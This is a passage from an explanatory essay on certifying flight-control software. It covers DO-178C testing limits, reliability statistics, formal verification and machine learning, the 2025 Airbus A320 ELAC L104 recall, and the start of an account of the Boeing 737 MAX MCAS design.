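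Tests could run every line of a program containing the Pentium's faulty division table, and take every decision both ways, without using the table's five bad cells. Code coverage also cannot reveal a function that the programmer left out, because there is no code to run. Tests that run every statement of a complicated source program may run 75% or less of the compiled machine instructions, according to an estimate cited in the tutorial. Level A therefore requires extra checks on instructions that engineers cannot trace to the source.

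The most serious error that testing can miss is a wrong requirement. On a flooded runway, an aircraft's wheels can slide over the water without spinning, and after a very soft landing the gear may carry too little weight to trigger its sensor. The spoiler program would then keep the panels down even though the aircraft was on the ground and needed them. Because the program would meet its requirement, it would have passed every review and test against it. Simulator trials and flight tests may expose the error, but only if someone thinks to try those conditions.

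Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to supply good requirements, so a company that follows the standard may correctly implement bad ones. The safety process also assigns the software a level, which determines how many checks it gets. If the process underestimates a hazard, the software gets a lower level and fewer checks. A misjudged hazard contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

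### What certification costs

There is little hard evidence on how much more certified software costs than ordinary software. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports a survey in which many aviation software developers thought the MC/DC requirement was difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant. The survey is about 25 years old and records the opinions of people who would benefit from a lighter rule.

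The data on airliner equipment suggest that MC/DC does not greatly increase the number of tests. Of about 20,300 logical expressions, 81% had a single condition, for which MC/DC needs the same two tests as the Level B rule. Only 1.5% had more than five conditions. But the number of tests may not be the main source of cost. Engineers must link each test to a requirement, work out the expected result, have someone review it, and often rerun the test when the program changes. The number of objectives is also a poor guide to cost, since one may take an afternoon to meet and another a year.

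Certification also takes time. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that some space projects used old computers with little memory, partly because certifying newer ones was so slow. Using an older computer may reduce safety if engineers have to squeeze the program to fit its memory.

### Three billion hours without a failure

All this work would matter less if engineers could simply run the finished program for long enough. Suppose that a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it survives a test of t hours is

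e^(−λt)

To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a test so long that a program failing at that rate would survive it only 5% of the time. This gives

t = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one per billion hours, the test must last about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a single failure.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | On one computer | On 100 computers |
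|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

A single failure would raise the testing time needed for the same confidence to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then corrected the fault, they would have a new program and, strictly speaking, would have to start testing again.

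Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument at NASA and then looked for ways around it. One was to extrapolate from early testing, since programs become more reliable as engineers fix bugs and the early improvement might predict the final failure rate. They fitted curves to the failure rates of six experimental programs. The first program failed on 98% of inputs after one correction and on about one in 1,300 after six. According to its curve, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

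Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They showed that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, a person with no other evidence should put the chance of another 1,000 hours without failure at only 50%. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or strong prior reasons to trust the program. They also found that testing a command-and-control system brought diminishing returns. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total test time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing removes the bugs that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

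A target of one failure per billion hours seems reasonable. At that rate, there is about a 10% chance that a given critical system will fail at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

A better objection is that faster computers could make such long tests practical. If an emulator ran flight software 1,000 times faster than real time, 1,000 of them could complete 3 billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to their argument and accepted that simulation had made very long tests feasible, but they thought the test equipment would then be in doubt. Someone has to write the program that invents the flights and the program that decides whether each answer is right. If there is even one chance in 1,000 that the simulated flights leave out a dangerous condition,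 another billion hours of them will add little confidence in the software.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. This is compatible with the 1993 papers, which ruled out only extreme claims. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore also argues that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

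### Can other evidence fill the gap?

DO-178C rests on the idea that a careful process produces good software. The drafters of an earlier version, DO-178A, looked for a way to set numerical targets for software errors and gave up because they did not trust the available methods. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding a very low failure rate and then, because nobody could prove it, accepting a form of certification that was not up to the job. They also calculated how far a good track record can take us. If a method has worked on all of its first *n* projects, and we had no opinion about it beforehand, the expected chance that it works next time is

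(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If 50 out of 50 earlier programs had met the target, the chance that the next one would meet it would be about 98%. In practice, we could not even know that all 50 had succeeded, because nobody can measure whether each program met the target.

Holloway and Graydon also found that, in many places, neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explain why a given set of objectives should be enough. The committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but not on the reasons, and still less on why an objective belonged at one level rather than another. The objectives can still be useful, but they rest largely on the experience of the people who chose them.

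Process evidence is more persuasive as evidence that a program has no dangerous faults, and so will never fail dangerously however long it runs. Suppose reviewers are 99.9% sure that a program has no such faults, and tests show that even if the reviewers are wrong, it fails at most once in 10,000 hours. The chance of failure in any hour is then at most about one in 10 million. That is far lower than tests alone could show, but still 100 times too high for a catastrophic failure. The reviewers would have to be 99.999% sure, and it is hard to see what could justify that much confidence in a large program.

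Service history provides evidence from real flights. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,300 hours a year, would log 16.5 million hours annually. Two years without a failure would support a claim of about one failure in 10 million hours, but a claim of one in a billion would take around 180 failure-free years. Such claims also require that the software stayed the same, that future flights will be like past ones, and that crews noticed and reported every failure. Even a good service record doesn't rule out a serious failure. Switches in the US telephone network reportedly met their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

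The FAA considers service history when a manufacturer wants to reuse old software. The manufacturer must look for safety problems, airworthiness directives and unresolved bug reports, and plan how to deal with them. If the history is acceptable, its software level is high enough and the software will not change, the original approval can stand. Otherwise the manufacturer must analyse what each change affects and repeat the relevant checks. This seems a sensible use of service history, which can give grounds for rejecting a program even where it cannot prove that the program meets the target.

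Designers can also arrange the aircraft so that no single program has to be so reliable. For example, a separate circuit with its own height sensor could block the spoilers until the aircraft was almost on the ground. If the software raised them wrongly once in 100,000 hours and the circuit failed to block them once in 10,000 times, the combined rate would be one in a billion hours. Testing the software to that lower standard would take 100 computers about four months. This calculation holds only if the software and the circuit don't share a cause of failure, such as a wrong height reading that reaches both.

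Writing several versions of the same program is less convincing. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs, with a vote on every answer. At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours if the versions failed independently. Without that assumption, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Multiple versions improve reliability, but nobody can say by how much at the level that aircraft need. Even if two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

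*Design for validation* quotes Brian Perry of the British Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the Airbus A320, as admitting that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software. Under more cautious UK nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Testing can demonstrate that level of reliability for reactor software. The one-in-a-billion figure for flight software is best understood as a design aim that nobody has measured.

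### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification, which Intel took up after the Pentium affair, covers even the inputs that no tester would think of. An engineer writes a specification in mathematical language, then proves that the program satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. RTCA published a supplement on formal verification, DO-333, alongside DO-178C.

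The method works on real software. CompCert, a compiler from 2005, has a proof that the machine instructions it produces behave as the source program does, which closes one of the gaps that coverage leaves. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in verifying software. seL4, an operating system kernel that controls how other programs use the processor and memory, also has a proof that its code does what its specification requires.

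The main obstacle to formal verification has been the labor it requires. The proofs for CompCert have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), and verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. AI is now changing this. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification specialist found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human to manage the project. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected AI to make formal verification mainstream because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the AI can try again, so a false step only wastes time.

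In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first found and patched bugs that would have made a property false.

These proofs are narrower than the one for seL4, so it is not fair to compare 123 libraries with one kernel by number alone. One of the proofs covers test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a family of processors with an open design. It shows that the programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they run only one task at a time. It does not show that the library gives the right answers, or that it is safe with larger inputs or in programs that run several tasks at once. A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler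 and the chip work correctly, unless someone has verified those too.

The spoiler program could have a perfect proof against memory errors and still contain the "but not both" mistake. A proof that the code meets its low-level requirement would catch that mistake but would not solve the problem of the flooded runway. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that proofs apply to a formal description of a product, not to the product in the real world. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. If proofs take little effort to produce, coding errors should become much rarer, and engineers could then spend more time on the specification, which Kleppmann expects to become the hard part.

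When an AI writes a proof about flight software and a separate program checks it, the checker may need more scrutiny than the AI. DO-178C requires engineers to qualify a tool, or show that they can rely on it, mainly when nobody verifies its output. The checker verifies the AI's proof, but engineers need other evidence that the checker is reliable.

### Components that learn from examples

Software that uses machine learning fits DO-178C badly. Engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing its rules, and the result is a large set of numbers that no reviewer can compare with a requirement. Structural coverage also shows little about such software, because a typical network runs almost the same instructions for every picture. Testing it on one photograph could run nearly all the code and reveal almost nothing about whether it recognises others.

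Early proposals addressed the less critical levels. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a learned component can meet the Level D objectives despite major incompatibilities with the usual methods. This is plausible because Level D requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) goes one level higher, to Level C, with a network that reads signs beside runways. It treats the trained network as the low-level requirements and the architecture, then uses tests to show that the network complies with the high-level requirements. It relies on EASA's guidance for some objectives that DO-178C handles differently.

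EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI in aviation in November 2025 (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07). A learned component depends more heavily on testing than ordinary software does, because reviewers can't read its logic. This may be manageable at Level C, where the limit for a major failure is about one in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or four months on 100 computers. At Level A, the same approach would again require 3 billion hours. Even at Level C, the test pictures have to resemble what the aircraft will meet. A network that has been shown only clean signs in good weather could pass every test and still misread a sign half covered in snow.

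## The Airbus A320 flight computer recall of 2025

On 28 November 2025, Airbus told airlines to change the flight control software in about 6,000 A320-family airliners, roughly half of those in service. Four weeks earlier, one A320 had briefly pitched nose-down by itself, and Airbus suspected that radiation had corrupted data in a flight computer. Ordinary software tests are poor at catching this kind of failure, because they check how the program behaves when the memory still holds what the program stored in it.

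### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, New Jersey, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico in smooth air and clear weather. At 17:48 UTC its nose dropped and it lost about 100 feet (30 metres). Of the 124 people aboard, 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, Florida. This account comes from the preliminary report that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published in January 2026, the text of which is reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site.

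The autopilot stayed on throughout. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* quotes JetBlue's fault report to the FAA, which records a pitch fault in ELAC 2, one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers. JetBlue's technical staff used the flight recorder data to identify that computer as the cause, and technicians replaced it.

The upset lasted only four or five seconds, as one member of a mailing list for safety engineers pointed out in the discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*. Some early accounts made the event look far worse, and one website reported that the aircraft fell 14,500 feet in five minutes. The crew presumably made that long descent deliberately, on the way to Tampa.

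A drop of 100 feet can still hurt people. If an aircraft accelerates downwards faster than gravity, anyone without a seat belt rises towards the ceiling. A smooth dip and recovery of 100 feet over five seconds would need only about half the acceleration of gravity, so part of the actual movement was probably sharper.

### What the elevator aileron computer does

The ELAC turns movements of the pilot's side-stick into commands for the elevators, the hinged panels on the tail that raise or lower the nose (Al Jazeera, *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident*, 2025). It also controls the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and carries out the autopilot's commands. It stops excessive or accidental inputs from taking the aircraft outside its safe limits (Kammel and Philip, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, 2025).

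ELAC 2 normally moves the elevators. If it fails, ELAC 1 takes over in a handover called a switchover. According to Aviation A2Z's *Airbus A320 grounded amid software update* (2025), the backup should take over seamlessly, but that requires both computers to have calculated the same elevator position. Suppose level flight needs the elevators at 1 degree, but ELAC 1 has calculated 3 degrees. When it takes over, the elevators jump by 2 degrees and the aircraft pitches.

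In *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, relayed early information from the US authorities that the pitch-down "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover". ELAC 2 may have moved the elevators wrongly until the switchover ended the problem, or the switchover itself may have caused the jolt. In its January report, the NTSB named a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor but did not mention the switchover or radiation.

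### How a particle flips a bit

Radiation at cruising altitude comes mainly from galactic cosmic rays and bursts of energetic particles from the Sun, according to *Nowcasting of Aviation Radiation Using Geospace Environment Properties* (2025). Many cosmic rays are protons that exploding stars have accelerated to nearly the speed of light. The Space.com article *Struck by a cosmic ray* describes how they hit air molecules and produce showers of other particles, including neutrons.

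A memory cell stores a 0 or a 1 as a small electric charge or as the state of a few transistors. A neutron carries no charge, but if it hits an atom in the chip, the fragments leave a trail of charge. If enough charge collects in one cell, its value flips. This is called a single event upset, and it lasts only until the program next writes to the cell. Less often, a particle sets off a current that burns out the device, causing an ordinary random hardware failure.

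The rate of upsets rises with altitude because there is less air overhead to absorb the particles. At 35,000 feet, about three quarters of the atmosphere lies below the aircraft. The Earth's magnetic field also deflects many particles, but least effectively near the poles. Newer electronics may be more vulnerable. Matthew Owens, a space physicist quoted in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*, says that particles penetrate smaller and lighter equipment more easily.

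*Single Event Upset*, published by SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre, cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of memory at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. Radiation at cruising altitude was then nearly ten times its normal level, so the normal rate would be about 6 errors per hour per gigabyte. At that rate, a computer with one megabyte of memory would have an error about once every 170 hours, and 6,000 such computers, each flying nine hours a day, would have more than 300 errors daily.

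These figures are rough, since chips differ greatly in sensitivity, but they suggest that upsets are routine and nearly always harmless. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), a software engineer who helped write DO-178C, also suspects that upsets happen quite often, especially at cruising altitude, and that most aircraft systems cope with them.

### Catching a flipped bit

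The simplest protection is parity. The computer stores one extra bit with each number, chosen so that the count of ones is even. The number 20 is 00010100 in binary, which has two ones, so the extra bit is 0. If a particle flips one bit, the count becomes odd and the computer detects the error. Parity can't identify which bit flipped, though, and it misses two flips in the same number because the count stays even.

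An error-correcting code uses several parity checks on overlapping groups of bits. In the best-known version, the Hamming code, seven bits hold a four-bit number and three check bits. The first check covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the bit in position 6 flips, the second and third checks fail while the first passes, and no other position gives that result. The memory can then flip the bit back. Airliners typically use memory with such a code, but as Daniels points out, the code doesn't protect the processor's registers and cache, where the program does its calculations.

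Software can add further protection by storing an important value three times. The landing gear software of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If a program stores an elevator command of 2.0 degrees as the number 20 and a particle flips one bit of the first copy, the program can still recover 20 from the other two.

| Copy | Stored value | After the strike | Value the program reads |
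|---|---|---|---|
| First | 00010100 | 01010100 | 84 |
| Second | 00010100 | 00010100 | 20 |
| Third, inverted | 11101011 | 11101011 | 20 |

With only the damaged copy, the program would command 8.4 degrees. Instead, it takes the value stored in two of the three copies, 20, and writes it over the damaged one. This majority vote would give the wrong value only if a second particle flipped the same bit in another copy before the repair.

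The inverted copy helps detect a fault that wipes all three copies to zeros. Three plain copies would then agree on 0, whereas with one inverted, the program would read 0, 0 and 255. The majority would still be wrong, but the disagreement in all eight bits would show that more than a single bit flip had occurred.

The main defence in aircraft is redundancy, which works well against particle strikes because a strike normally affects only one channel. Aircraft makers could also buy chips designed to resist radiation, as satellite makers often do, but these are bigger, heavier and slower, and they use more power.

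Regulators have covered the problem for years. Daniels lists an FAA report on countermeasures from 2016, an EASA certification memorandum from 2018 and an EASA safety bulletin revised in 2021. A companion document to DO-178C also recommends programming habits, such as not testing whether two values are exactly equal. Suppose a program should stop a process when a counter reaches 10. If a flipped bit changes the counter from 8 to 12, a test for "equal to 10" won't stop the process, but a test for "10 or more" will.

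Engineers can test a circuit by placing it in a beam of particles. ANSTO's *When solar radiation grounds our planes* recommends an Australian accelerator for this purpose. But the results apply to the program running during the test, and don't cover a later version that keeps new data in an unprotected place.

### What changed in version L104

Airbus developed L104, a version of the ELAC software, to make the A320 safer. Normally the flight computers prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall. After certain failures they fall back to a simpler mode called alternate law, in which the A320 previously had no such protection. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists two main additions in L104: a limit on how far the nose can rise in alternate law, and a change that kept the existing protections working when the aircraft lost both systems that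 damp side-to-side swinging. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* encourages airlines to install such upgrades, which the company supplied free.

Airbus's alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), limits the vulnerability to the ELAC B computer running L104 software. Earlier software on the ELAC B, including the previous version, L103+, was safe, and so was all software on another model, the ELAC E. Particles strike an ELAC B equally often whichever software it runs, so the difference must lie in how L104 handles a corrupted value.

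Airbus has not explained that difference. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a new function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the program lacked enough protection for the data, such as keeping three copies. Daniels describes this as a guess. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Ladkin (2025), another safety specialist, suggests that a condition in the new code might be more sensitive to a flipped bit than anything in the old code.

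Even a small amount of unprotected data could cause trouble. At 6 errors per hour per gigabyte, a single 32-bit value would be corrupted about once in 42 million hours. If every such error were dangerous, that rate would be 24 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Six thousand aircraft together fly about 20 million hours a year, so the value would be corrupted on one of them about every two years. The true rate could easily be ten times higher or lower, and many errors would change the value too little to matter. Even so, Daniels' explanation is at least consistent with one incident in a large fleet.

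The alert covers all the newer A320neo models with L104, but older aircraft only if they have upturned wingtips called sharklets or a function that reduces the load on the wings in gusts. The fault could be connected with that function, or these aircraft may have less structural strength to spare if the elevators move suddenly.

If Daniels is right, this was a systematic fault with a random trigger, since only a particle striking the right bit could expose it. Even tests that covered all of the code would miss such a fault unless engineers also corrupted the data on purpose.

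Responsibility for the software is also unclear. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that the computer met Airbus's specifications and that the function in question depended on software outside Thales's responsibility. In the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, which includes Daniels (2025), Ladkin wrote that everyone was astonished that the developers had got the system right, developed it further and then got it wrong.

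### Solar radiation or a cosmic ray?

In its first public statement, Airbus (2025) wrote that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The alert to airlines mentioned solar flares. According to SIDC, Airbus engineers ran many scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulic parts, and ruled out everything except an upset caused by radiation. This is reasonable evidence that a flipped bit could have caused the pitch-down, but it doesn't prove that one did, because an upset leaves no physical trace.

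Space-weather scientists soon objected to the solar part of the explanation. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer called the reference to intense solar radiation puzzling, because radiation on 30 October was normal for that altitude and did not rise tenfold until 11 November. SIDC agrees that no burst of solar protons was in progress and considers a cosmic ray the most plausible cause. The aircraft was also over the Gulf of Mexico, far from the polar routes where solar particles have the most effect.

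The scientists seem right about this, and their correction makes the recall look more necessary. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so every flight with L104 was at some risk. If L104 had been vulnerable only during strong solar storms, airlines could perhaps have waited and watched the space-weather forecast.

Lawyers for the injured passengers dispute the radiation account. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales in federal court in Tampa. They allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot problem across its fleet that caused sudden pitch changes during ELAC switchovers. They also point out that the French notice mentions a switchover but not solar radiation.

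The French notice only weakly supports this claim. Its two sentences of preliminary information describe when the pitch-down happened but do not explain why. A particle strike could itself have caused ELAC 2 to fail and triggered the switchover. The allegation that JetBlue knew of earlier cases is more important, because rare particle strikes would be hard to reconcile with a series of similar events. The plaintiffs make this allegation "upon information and belief", which means they have yet to prove it.

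Dyer compares the incident with Qantas flight 72 in 2008, when an Airbus A330 pitched down violently and injured more than 100 people. One of its sensor units produced false spikes in the measured angle between the wings and the airflow, and a limitation in the flight control software let two spikes 1.2 seconds apart trigger a nose-down command. Dyer, who advised that investigation, thinks a particle probably caused the spikes, but SIDC reports that the investigators considered this extremely unlikely. Whatever the cause, the software should not have acted on the spikes, and flight control software should not act on a flipped bit in an ELAC either.

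The NTSB's investigation of the JetBlue incident was still open in August 2026, and the cause had not been determined. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) still described the ELAC malfunction as only a "possible contributing factor".

A severe solar storm remains a separate danger. Dyer says that solar radiation can reach a thousand times the level of cosmic rays. The University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* (2026) estimates that upsets could rise from a few per hour to thousands in an extreme storm. Redundancy would also offer less protection, because if each of two computers became a thousand times more likely to fail in a given hour, the chance of both failing in that hour would rise a millionfold, even if the failures were otherwise independent. The Surrey researchers argue that aviation rules deal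 mostly with routine radiation, and they propose a scale that airlines could use to decide when to reroute or ground flights.

### Grounding 6,000 aircraft

EASA and the FAA issued emergency airworthiness directives on 28 November. EASA's *AD No.: 2025-0268-E* (2025) named L104 as the affected version and L103+ as the replacement. Airlines had to replace L104 before an aircraft's next flight, although they could first fly the aircraft empty to a maintenance base. The regulators acted because, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. The FAA added that the aircraft might then be unable to continue flying and land safely.

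In early forecasts, Kammel and Philip reported that about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware, and The National (2025) warned that hundreds might be out of service for weeks. "Hardware" was a little misleading, because the computers were replaced to install new software. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Spriggs (2025) suggested that airlines could load the software directly into newer aircraft but had to swap the computers in older ones, and Airbus's instructions confirm this. Where loading was impossible, technicians removed both ELACs and fitted two that already contained L103+. Airbus allowed three hours of labour for this.

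According to Airbus (2025), fewer than 100 of the 6,000 aircraft still needed the change by 1 December. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* gives the figures for individual airlines.

| Airline | Aircraft to change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American | 209 | Finished by Saturday morning |
| JetBlue | 150 | 50 still grounded on Sunday afternoon |
| Frontier | 144 | Finished over the weekend with no cancellations |
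| Delta | About 50 | Finished by Monday with no effect on flights |
| United | 6 | Expected minor disruption to a few flights |

JetBlue fared worst because A320s and A321s make up most of its single-aisle fleet. Elsewhere, DW's *Major software update for Airbus A320 may disrupt air travel* (2025) reported widespread delays and cancellations on the first day, while the UK regulator expected only some. The A320neo carrying Pope Leo XIV on a foreign trip also had to wait for its modification.

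The repair cost little. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 US aircraft needed three hours of labour each, at $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 in total. It gives no figure for parts. At the same rate, labour for all 6,000 aircraft would come to about $1.5 million, or 0.3% of the $475 million that Intel set aside for the Pentium. The full cost was higher because it included cancelled flights, idle aircraft, replacement computers and overtime on a holiday weekend.

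The lawsuit may add to the cost, though probably not by much. The three passengers seek more than $75,000, the minimum for many cases in US federal court, so the figure gives little idea of what they might receive. If JetBlue ignored earlier warnings, the damages could be larger and other passengers might sue.

### Why the disruption stayed short

Airlines could fix the problem without knowing its exact cause by returning to L103+, an earlier software version that regulators had already approved and that ran on the same computers. Nobody had to write and test a new program or train pilots to use it. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had no earlier version of the plane's software to return to, which is one reason the MAX was grounded for so much longer.

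Practical details also helped. Technicians could tell from a part number whether a computer had L104. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), they could load the old software between flights, in a few hours at most. Airlines with enough technicians could work through the night, when many short-haul aircraft are on the ground. Either the number of older aircraft that needed replacement computers was manageable, or spares arrived faster than early reports had assumed.

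Going back to L103+ removed the safety protections that L104 had added. This was acceptable because those protections matter only after other equipment has failed, and the A320 had flown without them for decades. Their absence could still matter if a crew in alternate law pulled the nose up too far.

EASA's July 2026 directive keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install any later ELAC version that Airbus approves. Daniels assumes that Airbus intends to bring the new functions back with better protection against upsets. L104 is no longer listed among the safety enhancements in Airbus' *A320 family Digest of available enhancements* (2026).

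## The flight control software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. US regulators then grounded the model for 20 months, whereas airlines dealt with the A320's software in days. The grounding lost Boeing a great deal of money and trust. In both crashes, a flight control program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), acted on a false reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The fault was in Boeing's specification, which the program followed correctly.

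### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they sit higher and farther forward. In its review, the FAA (2020) explains that these engines make the control column feel too light in a few unusual manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall. A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The rules require aircraft to be designed so that pilots must pull the column harder as they get closer to a stall.

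According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, Boeing also needed MCAS to make the MAX handle so much like the older model that pilots could switch without simulator training.

MCAS made the column feel heavier by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. Pilots control pitch from moment to moment with the elevators, which are hinged to the stabiliser's rear edge. Pilots tilt the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without anyone pushing or pulling the column. If the stabiliser is far enough out of trim, the elevators cannot counteract it.

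MCAS ran only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack was high. It moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed, it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. At high speed, where the same movement has more effect, the limit was 0.6 degrees. Once the angle of attack fell, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

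### How one false reading led to repeated commands

The MAX has two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side of the nose, and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, and it read only the vane on its own side. The computers alternated between flights. MCAS did not use the other vane or computer to check for errors.

Pilots could stop or reverse an MCAS command with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. Five seconds after they released the switches, the program reset, and if the angle-of-attack reading was still high, it issued another full command. Boeing assumed that pilots would restore the trim completely each time. If they restored only part of it, the errors added up. For example, if MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down three times and the pilot moved it back 1 degree each time, the aircraft would end up 4.5 degrees out of trim. A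 pilot who never touched the switches would have faced only one command, because the pilot's correction reset the program.

Boeing had also weakened an older protection. On other 737s, pulling the control column back stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active. Pilots could still cut power to the stabiliser's trim motor with two switches beside the thrust levers, and then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

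### A replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high

The first MAX to crash had been flying for Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, for about ten weeks. From 26 October 2018, the captain's airspeed and altitude readings repeatedly disappeared. The left vane's sensor had an intermittent break in its wiring and worked properly only above about 60°C. The aircraft's computers detected the break, so the pilots saw warning flags instead of numbers. Engineers kept resetting circuit breakers and releasing the aircraft after the tests passed. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the sensor.

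The replacement sensor was more dangerous because its wiring was sound, so its readings looked valid and the computers accepted them. Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair company, had refurbished it in 2017 and left it miscalibrated by about 21 degrees. The check after installation should have exposed the error. Boeing and the NTSB later fitted a sensor misaligned by 33 degrees, and the same procedure caught it. The Denpasar engineer had not written down the readings, although the maintenance company required it, and the photographs the engineer supplied of the test showed another aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that the FAA had revoked Xtra's repair certificate.

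That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on just after take-off and stayed on throughout the flight of about 96 minutes. The captain compared the instruments, found that those on the left were wrong and gave control to the first officer. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat warned that the aircraft was diving. After the aircraft had automatically trimmed its nose down three times, the captain cut power to the trim motor. When he restored power, the problem came back, so he cut it again and the crew flew on, trimming by hand.

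In Jakarta, the captain logged disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the stick shaker, the runaway trim or the use of the cutout switches. The engineer there flushed the air-pressure lines, tested the system and released the aircraft.

A second software fault made the bad sensor harder to find. Boeing's requirements called for an alert on every MAX when the two vanes differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds, but the software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had bought the display, and Lion Air was not one of them. In this case the software did depart from its requirement, and neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed before the aircraft entered service. Boeing found the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and scheduled a fix for 2020. KNKT concluded that if the alert had appeared,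 the crew would probably have reported it, which would have led engineers to check the vane's readings.

### Lion Air flight 610

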